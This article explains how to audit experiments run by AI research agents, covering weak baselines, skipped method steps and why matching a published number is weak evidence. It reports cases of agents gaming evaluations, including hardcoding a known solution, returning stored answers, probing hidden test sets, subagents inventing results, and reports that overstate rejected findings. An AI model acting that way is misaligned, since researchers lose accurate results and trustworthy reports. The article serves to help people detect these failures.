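# Wrong baselines and skipped steps in experiments run by AI agents, and how to check the implementation

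## Research agents, method specifications and baselines

A research agent is a language model with tools that plans experiments, writes and runs the code for them, and reports the results, over many steps and with little supervision. In machine learning, where experiments need only data and computers, using one is a bit like handing a project to a junior colleague. A researcher supplies a description of a method and, hours or days later, receives a table of results and some pages of text.

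Two errors are hard to see in a research agent's write-up. The agent may have compared the new method with a wrong, broken or badly tuned version of the old one, which makes it too easy for the new method to win. Or it may have skipped part of the new method, or replaced it with something easier, and then described the full method as if it had run it. Either error can occur without crashing the program or producing an odd-looking number, so finding them means checking the steps between the instructions and the result.

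### From task to report

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) defines AI agents as "language models connected to tools and run in a loop". A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, finds commands in that text (such as to open a file, run a script or search for a paper), executes them and returns the output to the model, which then writes the next command. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats each combination of model and harness as a separate agent. The 800 runs collected for that paper averaged 92 steps.

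How much independence an agent needs to count as a researcher is partly a matter of convention. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the system carry out at least one stage of research and choose its own next action within that stage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides a machine-learning study into seven steps: idea, hypothesis, experimental design, datasets, experiments, interpretation and report. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that carries out the whole sequence and then reviews its own manuscript. Often, though, a person decides on the idea and the method and leaves the rest to the agent. That case is the easiest to check because the code can be compared with a written method.

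In a typical run, the agent reads the task and any files provided, writes a plan, installs software, fetches the data and writes a training script. When a short trial fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the script and tries again. Once the trial works, it launches the full runs, waits for them to finish, copies the results from the logs into a table and drafts the text around it. Some prompts have the agent continue in rounds. One in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) tells the agent to select the most consequential unresolved questions, run experiments and controls on them, and finish only when it has met every stop criterion. The prompt also says that waiting, or repeating work just to add running time, does not count as a round of research.

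A run leaves behind artifacts and a trajectory. The artifacts are the files, including code, data, logs, checkpoints (saved copies of a partly or fully trained model) and result tables. The trajectory is the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and their outputs. The artifacts show what the final code does, while the trajectory also shows how the agent got there, including any runs whose files it later overwrote. Outsiders often have only part of this evidence. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% come with public code, but only 38% come with the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

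### Specifications, baselines and data splits

A specification is the written statement of what the agent must implement and run, such as a paper's method section, a task description or a plan. Implementation fidelity is how closely the code that ran matches the specification.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, use unusually full specifications. Their benchmark gives an agent a scientific paper and a follow-up direction from one of its authors, and each task description lists:

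- the direction and the background knowledge it needs
- the components that must stay fixed, so that the results remain comparable with the original paper
- the design space that the agent may explore
- the success conditions, and the files to hand in
- rules of conduct, for instance that every number in the new paper must trace to a log entry
- the computing resources

If a specification separates fixed components from a design space, an agent that changes a fixed component departs from the specification, while any choice inside the design space, good or bad, still follows it. Most specifications don't make this separation. *AI for Auto-Research*, a 2026 roadmap, points out that research coding means implementing underspecified algorithms and reproducing design choices that the original researchers left implicit, so the agent has to fill some gaps itself.

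An agent's own plan can also serve as a specification. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) uses "plan/execution mismatch" for runs whose files differ from the plan or the manuscript, such as when the plan includes a baseline that is missing from the code.

A baseline is the existing or simpler method against which a researcher compares a new one. An accuracy of 92% means little until one knows what the old method scores on the same data. *ResearchGym*, a benchmark by Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), keeps the datasets, evaluation code and baseline implementations from a published paper's repository, withholds the paper's own method, and has the agent try to beat the baselines. When the agent must instead build or configure the baseline itself, it controls both sides of the comparison. A wrong baseline is a method other than the one in the specification, or one that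 does not help answer the research question when used for comparison. A weak baseline is the right method, run so badly that beating it shows little.

Researchers split their data into training, validation and test sets to keep the comparison fair. They train the model on the training set and use the validation set to choose settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. They don't use the test set until the settings are final, because the highest of several scores tends to overstate the true accuracy. Suppose five settings are equally good and each score has an independent, normally distributed chance error with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The highest score will then overstate the true accuracy by about 0.6 points on average. Scoring the chosen setting on a test set that played no part in the choice removes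 this bias.

Training also introduces chance, because it starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and repeating a run with several seeds shows how much the result varies by chance. An ablation is a rerun with one component removed, to see what that component contributes.

### An example with eight requirements

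Take an invented experiment. A researcher wants to know whether a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories, becomes more accurate when training discourages large weights. The new method adds a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; 0.01 \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term is the average error of the network $f_w$ on the $n$ training examples. The second is 0.01 times the sum of the squared weights. It adds $0.02\,w_j$ to the gradient for each weight $w_j$, so training pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size. The baseline is the same classifier without the second term. The specification has eight requirements:

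1. Both versions train on the full training set.
2. The loss of the new method contains the penalty.
3. Both versions use the same network.
4. The learning rate of each version comes from the same five candidate values.
5. The agent makes that choice on validation data.
6. The agent uses the test set once, at the end.
7. Each version runs with five seeds.
8. A further run sets the penalty to zero, and this run must reproduce the baseline.

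The zero-penalty run is an ablation that also serves as an intermediate check, a test of one step before the final result. Setting the coefficient to zero reduces the formula to the baseline's loss, so the two versions should give the same numbers with the same seed and learning rate, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware. If they don't, they differ in something besides the penalty. Passing doesn't show that the penalty is implemented correctly, because a script that never adds it to the loss would also pass.

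This short list doesn't specify how many seeds to use when choosing the learning rate, so using one seed or all five would satisfy it. An agent that tries the learning rates with one seed needs 19 training runs: ten to try the learning rates, eight to repeat the two winners on the other four seeds, and one with the penalty at zero. Trying every learning rate on every seed takes 51 runs in all. Tuning only the penalised version and giving the baseline a default learning rate would cut the 19 runs to 15, but would violate requirement 4.

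### Four questions about one result

Suppose the agent reports that the penalty raised test accuracy from 91.2% to 92.0%. A reader can ask four questions about this claim, and each requires different evidence.

| Question | Where the evidence lies | A way for the penalty experiment to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the code run? | Logs, error messages, output files | Training crashes on the third seed |
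| Did the code carry out the specification? | Code and logs, set against the written requirements | The script computes the penalty but never adds it to the loss |
| Was the comparison fair? | The treatment of both versions, side by side | The penalised version gets five learning rates and the baseline gets one |
| Does the result support the claim? | Size of the gain, spread across seeds, range of data | The gain of 0.8 points is smaller than the typical difference between seeds |

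Fidelity and fairness overlap in this example because the specification requires equal tuning, but an experiment can have one without the other. An agent that trains both versions on half the data departs from the specification but still compares them fairly. If a specification calls for tuning only the new method, an agent that follows it exactly makes an unfair comparison. A faithful, fair experiment on a single dataset would still not support the claim that the penalty helps classifiers in general.

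Tools more exact than a training script leave the same kind of gap. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) explains that a formal proof establishes that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the author's claim. A physical simulation solves a discretised model, but someone still has to confirm that the model and its parameters are the stated ones. The paper's audit procedure therefore starts by writing down, in the author's words, what needs verifying, and it allows the verdict "undecided" when, for example, the claim is too ambiguous to check.

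Lee and colleagues make a similar division when they grade submissions. Integrity means the claims are free of fabrication and can be verified, completeness means the required paper, code and records are there, and sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's conditions. A submission can pass on one and fail on another, and reading the manuscript alone will not show which. *RECLAIM* (2026) notes that evaluations of autonomous research systems review the manuscript without checking whether the reported results hold.

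By late 2026, AI agents can usually produce research code that runs. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that agents debugged rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers over six days. People stepped in for logistics, such as patching a bug in the harness, and researchers who had written two unpublished papers graded the output. On the preprint platform alphaXiv, agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies with code and data in twelve weeks between August and November, while people set the directions and budgets, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026). Engineering faults such as crashes and numerical overflows made up only 7.9% of the failures that Fei and colleagues recorded. This figure doesn't measure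 how many runs went well, but it does show that most failures now occur in code that runs.

### Cheating, error and disclosed compromise

Some gaps between specification and code are deliberate. Fei and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to learn from training pairs how to solve a family of differential equations. For one equation, the README gave the exact solution, sin(πx). The agent submitted that formula without ever reading the training data, and its error score was close to zero. Its messages show that it did this on purpose.

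Other gaps are mistakes. In a run that Lee and colleagues examined, an agent planned to test four variants at two sizes, but its launch script included them at only one size. The agent then built its completion check from the launch script's list instead of the plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing. Nothing in their account suggests an attempt to deceive.

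In a disclosed compromise, the agent departs from the specification and says so. If the agent in the penalty experiment runs two seeds instead of five and reports that it did so for lack of time, requirement 7 is still unmet, but the reader can discount the result accordingly. If the agent doesn't report this, it has made a silent omission, meaning that it neither carried out a specified step nor reported it as missing. In a silent substitution, the agent replaces a step with something easier and does not mention it. The location of a disclosure also matters. In another run from Fei and colleagues, a program returned a stored answer by default and performed the required search only when someone set a special flag, which the grading run never did. A comment in the code explained this openly, but only a reader who opened the file would see it.

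It can be hard to tell which of these groups a case belongs to, but a fidelity check mostly doesn't need to. If the penalty is missing from the loss, the agent may have made a mistake in one line, or it may have deleted the penalty deliberately after getting a higher number without it. Comparing the loss with and without the penalty reveals the omission in either case, and the fix is the same. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their runs, but they found five instances of subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) inventing or misrepresenting results. The main agent, which had been instructed to double-check their work, caught all five without anyone having to establish why they happened.

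An agent's intent affects how far to trust the rest of its work and what counts as evidence. A test that the agent writes and runs itself may be good enough to catch honest mistakes. If the agent might be gaming the result, the check has to rely on something the agent cannot edit.

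## Why a matching final number is weak evidence

When a research agent reimplements a published method, the quickest check is to compare its final number with the one in the paper. A close match, such as 91.9% accuracy against the paper's 92.0%, is weak evidence that the agent's script does what the paper describes, because many different programs give 91.9%, including some that leave out the method. The more often programs that don't follow the paper match its number, the weaker the evidence from a match.

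### How different programs reach the same number

Accuracy summarizes thousands of predictions in one number. On a test set of 10,000 images, any program that gets 9,200 right scores 92.0%, whichever images those are and however it arrived at its answers. Because training involves chance, a reviewer also has to accept figures close to the published one. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 30 well-known machine-learning studies. For a study of passage search, they set a target of 0.78 for recall in the top 20 results and accepted anything from 0.73 to 0.80. The agents were running a scaled-down version of the study, so a much narrower range could have led the researchers to reject sound work.

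The width of that range matters. In the penalty experiment, suppose the published accuracy is 92.0%, a faithful script also averages 92.0%, and a script that never adds the penalty to the loss averages 91.2%. Single runs are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

| Figure compared with the published 92.0% | Accepted distance | Faithful script matches | Script without the penalty matches | Ratio |
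|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 1 point | 95% | 66% | 1.5 |
| One seed | 0.5 points | 68% | 27% | 2.5 |
| Average of five seeds | 0.5 points | 97% | 9% | 11 |

The ratio in the last column shows how strongly a match suggests that the script is faithful. With one seed and a wide range, the broken script matches two times out of three, so a match is weak evidence. Averaging five seeds reduces the scatter to about 0.22 points, and a match is then eleven times as likely from the faithful script as from the broken one.

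Comparing results across seeds can reveal a missing step only if that step changes the number. If the penalty made no difference to accuracy, the scripts with and without it would match equally often, and running more seeds would not help tell them apart. A script that just prints 92.0 matches every time, more often than the faithful script does.

### What a match is worth

Nobody knows how often unfaithful implementations match the published number, because there are so many ways to be unfaithful. Invented rates can still illustrate how a match changes the probability that an implementation is faithful. Suppose 600 of 1,000 implementations are faithful, and 80% of the faithful ones and 40% of the unfaithful ones match. Then 480 faithful and 160 unfaithful implementations match, so a match raises the probability from 60% to 75%.

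We can now add an intermediate check, such as a test of one component, that 95% of faithful implementations and 20% of unfaithful ones pass. We assume for now that, within each group, passing this check is independent of matching the number.

| Outcome | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share that is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Number matches | 480 | 160 | 75% |
| Number matches, check passes | 456 | 32 | 93% |
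| Number matches, check fails | 24 | 128 | 16% |
| Number misses, check passes | 114 | 48 | 70% |
| Number misses, check fails | 6 | 192 | 3% |

An implementation that matches the final number but fails the check is probably unfaithful. One that passes the check but misses the number is almost as credible as one that matches the number but hasn't been checked.

Writing the calculation as odds makes the role of independence visible. Let $F$ stand for faithful, $U$ for unfaithful, $M$ for a match and $C$ for a passed check:

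$$\frac{P(F \mid M, C)}{P(U \mid M, C)} \;=\; \frac{P(F)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(M \mid F)}{P(M \mid U)} \times \frac{P(C \mid F, M)}{P(C \mid U, M)}$$

With the rates above, the odds of fidelity are 1.5 × 2 × 4.75 = 14.25 to 1, a probability of 93%. The last factor, 4.75, applies only to programs that already match. If unfaithful programs that match are also more likely to pass the check, more than 20% of them will pass and the check will add less evidence. Suppose 80 of the 400 unfaithful programs still pass, but all 80 are among the 160 that match. Half of the unfaithful matches then pass, and the probability of fidelity is 85% instead of 93%.

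Recomputing the accuracy from the agent's saved predictions adds no evidence. It will succeed for every program whose accuracy matched, including one that copied its predictions, so the probability stays at 75%. Tests that the agent writes can have a milder version of this problem, since an agent that misread the loss formula may repeat the mistake in its test. A check is more useful if it could fail even when the accuracy is right. In the penalty experiment, one could compute the gradient for a single weight with and without the penalty and see whether the two differ by 0.02 times that weight.

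A match is also weaker evidence when the agent knows the published number, because it can keep revising its script until its result matches. Suppose it has three tries, each with the match rates above, and none of the revisions restores a missing step. Then 99% of faithful and 78% of unfaithful implementations will match at least once, and a match raises the probability that an implementation is faithful only from 60% to about 66%. This is a pessimistic case because some revisions fix real errors, but a reviewer who sees only the last attempt can't tell whether it applies.

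### Matches without the method

Yu and colleagues gave their agents several studies, including one on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes answers from passages found by a search. According to their summary of failures, the generator did not compile, so the agent replaced it with a lookup that returned exact string matches. The agent trained nothing, yet the run met its target. In their appendix, however, the generator answered from memory when the search failed and got 1.8% of those answers exactly right, compared with 42.1% when the search succeeded. On both accounts the run failed to test the method properly, but it met its target only according to the summary, so this case is less reliable than the ones from Fei and colleagues below.

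The agent that copied sin(πx) from a README instead of learning from training pairs also ignored the data for a second equation. It put the known starting condition into a textbook solution of the stated equation. An error close to zero normally suggests that a model has learned something, but the agent got this score without training a model.

In a run on international trade, the agent found the source paper and called its design well-defined and replicable. The paper used an index of how strongly a country specialises in an export and a statistical model that compares how groups change over time. The agent computed neither. Instead, it tested China's share of value added for a break in the trend, and it scored 1.0 on every dimension because its conclusion pointed in the same direction as the paper's. The task did not prescribe a method, so another design could have been legitimate. But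 when the only possible answers are "up" and "down", a random guess matches half the time, so agreement on direction is very weak evidence that the agent's analysis was sound.

Very close matches can come from circular experiments. One agent generated its own waveforms for a classification task, giving each class a curve built from two exponentials and adding noise. Its preprocessing then fitted the same kind of curve to every waveform, which recovered the parameters that defined the classes. This step raised accuracy from 40% to 68.8%. The published study reported the same gain of 28.8 points, and the agent took the agreement as validation.

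Another agent adjusted six parameters of a model to match the known decomposition temperatures of four compounds. It then reported that the model reproduced those temperatures to within 0.1 degrees and presented this as evidence for a mechanism. The grader gave the conclusion 0.9 out of 1, even though close agreement is unsurprising with six adjustable parameters and four targets.

### Faithful programs that miss the number

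In the invented example, 120 of the 600 faithful implementations miss the published number. Chance alone can cause such misses. In the penalty experiment, a faithful script run with one seed gives a result more than half a point from the published figure about a third of the time.

The published number may be wrong. If the original researchers ran five seeds and reported the best, their figure would be about 0.6 points too high on average, and a faithful five-seed average would differ from it by more than half a point more often than not. Errors in evaluation code can distort the number more. In one of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent calculating the error of weather forecasts divided by the number of latitudes, 121, instead of the number of longitudes, 240. This inflated every error by a factor of √(240/121), about 1.41, so the agent reported 37.9 metres instead of roughly 26.9. The ranking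 of the forecasting systems stayed the same, which made the mistake easy to miss. If a published paper contained this mistake, every correct reimplementation would come out 29% below its figure.

Agents often have less computing power than the original researchers, so small scale is a common cause of mismatched results. Yu and colleagues list two reproductions in which small scale reversed the advantage that the original paper claimed. One was of U-Net, a network that marks out structures in medical images, and the other was of SimCLR, which learns image features without labels. In the U-Net run, a shallower version beat the full network when data were scarce. This result doesn't contradict a claim about the full network with enough data, so a reviewer who took the reversal as proof of a coding error could reject a correct implementation.

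The SimCLR case is weaker evidence that small scale can reverse a comparison. According to the detailed account, the baselines never ran and the agent settled for showing performance above chance, so there was no comparison to reverse. In a third run, on an image classifier called the Vision Transformer, older convolutional networks did come out ahead, reversing the original result. But the agent had also skipped the large-scale pretraining that the original result depends on, so the run departed from the method as well as being small.

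An agent can draw the wrong conclusion from a small run. Fei and colleagues describe an agent that tested a vision method for robotic grasping on images of 64 × 64 pixels for 12 epochs, or passes through the training data. The original study used images of 4056 × 3040 pixels and 139 epochs, and reported success rates of 82–91%. The agent got 0% and declared the hypothesis falsified in its strong form, even though it had listed the differences in scale. The agent was right to disclose the cuts, but its result is almost no evidence about how the method performs at its intended scale.

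Sometimes the science is fine but the results file is badly formatted. An agent studying the energy surface of a chemical model did largely sound work but left two pairs of brackets out of its results file, so the grading program could not read it and gave the run zero. In Yu and colleagues' study, one parser failed because a results file used "acc" instead of "accuracy", although that run had other faults too.

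Established benchmarks have this problem too. *CORE-Bench Hard* tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. When its maintainers corrected a few grading errors by hand, the score of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 went up, which means some correct answers had been marked wrong. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that they spent three days validating the results before declaring the benchmark solved. A high score doesn't rule out the opposite error, where answers pass that should have failed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan, 2026) includes shortcuts among the things still worth studying on this benchmark once accuracy has levelled off.

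### Are hidden tests and held-out data enough?

A natural objection is that these false matches happen because the agent can see its target. If the agent never sees the test answers and someone else computes the score, it should need a working method to do well.

Scoring on held-out data exposes a program that has memorised its training examples or returns stored answers for the cases the agent could see. It also exposes invented results, because the grader computes the score from actual predictions. Suppose held-out scoring reduced the share of unfaithful implementations that match from 40% to 10%, while 80% of faithful ones still matched. A match would then raise the probability that an implementation is faithful from 60% to 92%, about as much as the match and the intermediate check did together.

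Testing on unseen data misses the unfaithful programs whose shortcuts also work on that data. The formula sin(πx) is correct for every input, so scoring it on new inputs doesn't expose the shortcut. Fei and colleagues found a similar case with Lorenz-96, a set of equations that imitates some features of weather. The agent was supposed to learn how the system behaves from sparse, noisy observations. Its program estimated one constant from the data as 8.004, replaced the estimate with the textbook value of 8, and solved the known equations from the exact starting points of the test cases. The error was 0.0, against 0.21 for the best earlier method. The test data came from those same equations, so the program would match it even if it was held back. The shortcut was detectable from the code and from an error too small for any method that learns from noisy data.

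An agent can also overfit to held-out data if it can query the score often enough. In a task on detecting network attacks, one agent trained reasonable classifiers, then sent the grader 128 submissions and kept the decision thresholds that scored best on the hidden test set, without ever seeing the test answers. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this problem, and a second test set that the agent can query only once would show how much of the gain was real.

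Hidden tests can leak in more direct ways. When the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating included extracting information about a hidden test suite. METR used the same runs to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

Even a hidden test that works perfectly measures only how good the predictions are. Suppose the agent in the penalty experiment leaves out the penalty and uses a larger network for the new method. The network's accuracy on unseen images may really rise to 92.0%, which is useful to someone who just wants a good classifier. But the researcher wanted to know whether the penalty helps, and this run provides no evidence on that. A badly tuned baseline causes a similar problem, because the test measures its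 low accuracy correctly but the comparison still exaggerates the new method's advantage.

Many research tasks produce no final number to check, and a language model grades the written report. In a historical study that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent reported a robustness check in which it had catalogued 30 statements from one text and 14 from another. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 and 11 features that the agent had scored by hand. The grading model gave the report 1.0 on every dimension without comparing it with the code.

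## How comparisons end up with wrong or weak baselines, and how to test a baseline

A baseline that scores too low exaggerates the new method's gain. The problem is easy to overlook because the experiment appears to have worked, so the agent has less reason to look for a bug than if the new method had scored badly.

### Wrong methods, copied numbers and missing simple methods

A baseline can have the right name but implement the wrong method. In the penalty experiment, the baseline should train without any pressure towards small weights. Suppose the agent trains both versions with AdamW, a popular optimiser (the routine that updates the weights). By default, the AdamW in the software library PyTorch shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The experiment would then measure the effect of adding the penalty to a baseline that already shrinks its weights. The zero-penalty run would not reveal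 this, because both versions use the same optimiser.

Human researchers make similar mistakes. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examined claims that neural networks solve the equations of fluid flow faster than standard numerical programs. One article making such a claim used a program for two-dimensional problems as the baseline for a one-dimensional problem. Another chose a good algorithm as the baseline, but its code ran orders of magnitude slower than McGreivy and Hakim's implementation of it.

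An agent can copy a baseline's published score instead of running the baseline, but this works only if the data, split, preprocessing and metric all match. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) reran published recommender systems, which suggest items such as films to users, and found problems that could make a copied score misleading. The code for one paper computed a standard ranking metric in an unusual way that the paper didn't mention. Another paper, on a method called SpectralCF, came with a test set in which popular films were far more common than a random split would produce. On that test set, SpectralCF's recall in the top 20 was 50% higher than that of the best simple method. On new random splits, its recall was 0.184, slightly below the 0.185 from recommending the most popular films to everyone. If an agent copied the published figure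 into a table of results from random splits, SpectralCF would look much too strong as a baseline, so a copied score can make a new method look worse than it is as well as better.

A comparison can also leave out a simple method that would have won. The original evaluation of CMN, a neural recommender, used data from the consumer-review site Epinions but did not include the most-popular rule as a baseline. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues added it, the rule put the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for CMN.

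### A load-forecasting run with a broken baseline

AutoResearchEval, Fei and colleagues' collection of agent runs, includes a clear example of a baseline that failed to train. The task was to forecast, on a small local device, the load of a building's heating and cooling system, and the agent had to find out whether a light, interpretable model could beat a deep network.

The agent handled much of the experiment well. It downloaded a real energy dataset, split it by time so the models never trained on future data, and computed the input scaling from the training period alone. It then trained an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time, and two generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. The smaller additive model's error was 22.4% lower than the LSTM's, and the agent made this its main result.

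The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R² was 0.076. This measure compares a model's squared errors with those of a constant forecast:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true load, $\hat{y}_i$ the forecast and $\bar{y}$ the average load. A perfect model scores 1, and a constant forecast of the average scores 0. An R² of 0.076 means that the LSTM's squared error was only 7.6% lower than the constant forecast's, and its root-mean-square error about 4% lower. The agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical.

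The agent also reviewed its own paper and wrote that the central claim rested on a baseline that was almost certainly broken, and that "the headline finding is therefore uninterpretable." It then left the 22.4% in the opening of the abstract, so anyone who read only the abstract would see a claim that the agent had already rejected.

Either of two simple fixes would have helped. Retraining the LSTM until it worked would have answered the original question. Adding a persistence forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one, would have taken one line of code and shown whether either model was useful. It was also unclear whether the additive model was useful. If the 22.4% is a reduction in root-mean-square error, that model's R² is about 0.44, which is also below the typical range.

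Ratios can make this kind of failure look like a large improvement. In another of Fei and colleagues' runs, an agent reported that a new object detector achieved a "9.8× improvement" over the standard one. On a precision score that runs from 0 to 1, the standard detector got 0.015 and the new one 0.15, while a usable detector needs well over 0.5. The agent argued that the relative improvement was the reliable finding, but a small absolute change gives a huge ratio when the denominator is close to zero, and neither detector worked well enough to show which design is better.

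### How much of a gain comes from tuning

A baseline that trains properly can still be weak if the agent runs it with default settings while tuning the new method. Let $M$ be the score of the tuned new method, and let $B_{\text{default}}$ and $B_{\text{tuned}}$ be the scores of the baseline before and after tuning. The observed gain then has two parts:

$$M - B_{\text{default}} \;=\; \underbrace{(M - B_{\text{tuned}})}_{\text{gain over a tuned baseline}} \;+\; \underbrace{(B_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{default}})}_{\text{tuning gap}}$$

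Suppose the new method reaches 91.4% accuracy, the tuned baseline 91.0% and the default baseline 89.2%. An agent that runs only the default baseline reports a gain of 2.2 points. Tuning the baseline would have gained 1.8 of those points without the new method, so the new method's gain over the tuned baseline is 0.4 points.

More seeds don't solve this problem. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.3 points and each version runs with five seeds, the standard error of a difference between two averages is

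$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{5} + \frac{0.3^2}{5}} \approx 0.19$$

The 2.2-point gain is more than eleven standard errors from zero, so the two scores will differ significantly under any test. But a significance test doesn't show whether the method or the settings caused the difference. Running more seeds would make the agent more certain of the gain, but the number would still be misleading.

The 0.4-point gain that remains after tuning the baseline is about two standard errors. With five seeds per version, a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.04 to 0.84, so the experiment doesn't quite rule out a gain of zero, although the result looked decisive before tuning. Eighteen seeds per version would reduce the standard error to 0.1.

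### Unequal inputs, compute and attempts

Sometimes the agent gives the new method information that the baseline doesn't get. In another forecasting run from Fei and colleagues, the agent reported an average error of 5.95% for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees. The LSTM's error was 48.79%, or 8.2 times as high, and the agent concluded that deep sequence models were unnecessary. But the code gave LightGBM the target's values from 1, 3, 24 and 168 hours earlier, along with rolling averages. It gave the LSTM inputs such as temperature and time of day but no past values of the target. According to a comment in the code, the past values and rolling averages went "to the shallow model only."

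The agent then analysed the inputs and found that the forecast depended mostly on the value one hour earlier. An LSTM can learn to use past values, but only if it receives them. The experiment therefore showed that knowing the previous hour's value helps, but gave little evidence about how trees compare with neural networks.

Extra attempts give a less visible advantage. An agent working on a fuzzy controller, which sets its outputs by graded rules, tried 15 combinations of six parameters for its own design and kept the best. Fei and colleagues note that it did not put equal effort into tuning the baseline, and that its controller also had three times the baseline's peak gain. Even if the two methods are equally good, the best of 15 settings scores on average 0.87 points above a single random setting, with the same half-point spread as in the earlier five-setting example. Some of that gap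 may come from better settings and some from luck, but none of it is evidence for the new design.

When the claim is about speed, McGreivy and Hakim require comparisons at equal accuracy or equal running time. Numerical solvers can trade accuracy for time, for instance by dividing space into fewer cells. If a neural network gives a rough answer in one second and a standard solver gives a very precise one in a hundred, the network isn't necessarily faster, because the solver might also produce a rough answer in a second. Without the rule, they point out, a solver could appear orders of magnitude faster than itself. They also require the baseline to be an efficient method for the equation in question.

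### Two audits of human research

Researchers were publishing weak comparisons long before AI agents ran experiments. For their 2019 audit, Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues searched four conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that used deep learning to recommend a short list of items. They looked for each paper's working code and at least one of its original datasets, and wrote to the researchers when either was missing. They obtained both for only seven of the papers.

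They then separated each paper's evaluation code from its training code and scored every method with the same evaluation. They mostly ran the neural methods with the settings their inventors had reported as best, but tuned each simple baseline with an automated search over 35 settings. Most of these baselines either were nearest-neighbour methods, which recommend what similar users liked or items similar to those a user already likes, or used short random walks on the graph of users and items.

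In six of the seven cases, the simple methods often beat the neural one. The seventh neural method clearly beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the audit, reports that simple methods can outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

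Weak baselines can spread from one paper to another. The paper that introduced NeuMF, a neural method, compared it with a nearest-neighbour method but varied only the number of neighbours. Tuning the nearest-neighbour method's other settings as well made it better than NeuMF on every metric on one of two datasets. By then, several papers were using NeuMF as a state-of-the-art baseline, and one of them had copied its settings from the original paper without retuning them for new data. An agent that looks for a strong baseline in the literature could easily choose NeuMF too.

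McGreivy and Hakim audited more papers, in a different field. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of a machine-learning solver for fluid-related equations with that of a standard numerical method. Of these, 76 claimed that the machine-learning solver was faster. McGreivy and Hakim checked the main claim of each of the 76 against their two rules, giving the article the benefit of the doubt. Sixty of the 76, or 79%, used a weak baseline, and another two may have. The 14 with strong baselines tended to claim smaller improvements.

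They also redid ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, which beat the machine-learning solver in seven. One claimed speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. Another solver, reported as 12 times faster than the standard method, was 35 to 500 times slower than a better one. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited articles on simple problems in one or two dimensions, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

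Selective reporting made the problem worse. For comparison, McGreivy and Hakim looked at 60 articles on physics-informed neural networks, a type of solver generally known to be slower than standard methods for these problems. Only 8% of those articles' abstracts mentioned relative efficiency, compared with 80% of the abstracts of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard method.

Agents learn from published papers and code, which contain many weak comparisons they could imitate. The audits can't establish that this is why agents use weak baselines, since an agent working towards a positive result could arrive at one without any example. The audits do show that a comparison can follow common practice in its field and still be unfair.

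### Testing the baseline before using it

A baseline test can start by reproducing the published result on the published setup, within a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose a paper reports 91.0% as the average of five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. A new average of five seeds should fall within about 0.4 points of that, or two standard errors of the difference between the two averages. A much lower score suggests a bug or missing training. A much higher score could mean better tuning or test data that leaked into training.

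Matching a baseline's published result is weak evidence that the implementation is faithful, but it is better evidence that the baseline is adequate. A baseline that performs as well as its inventors reported is probably not broken, even if its code differs from theirs in some detail. But the published result may itself be weak, as it was in many of the audited papers, so the other tests are still needed.

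Any baseline should also beat a trivial predictor, such as the most common category, the average value or the last observed value. This check takes minutes and would have caught the failed LSTM in the load-forecasting run, but it catches only severe failures. On a task with ten equally common categories, where guessing scores 10%, a default baseline at 89.2% would pass easily.

The baseline and the new method need the same tuning budget. Counting trials is simple, but it can be unfair if one method takes ten times longer per trial or has many more settings to explore, so the report should give both the number of trials and the compute. Trying five learning rates doesn't help the baseline if all five are too small for it, and a best value at the edge of the range suggests that the search should go further.

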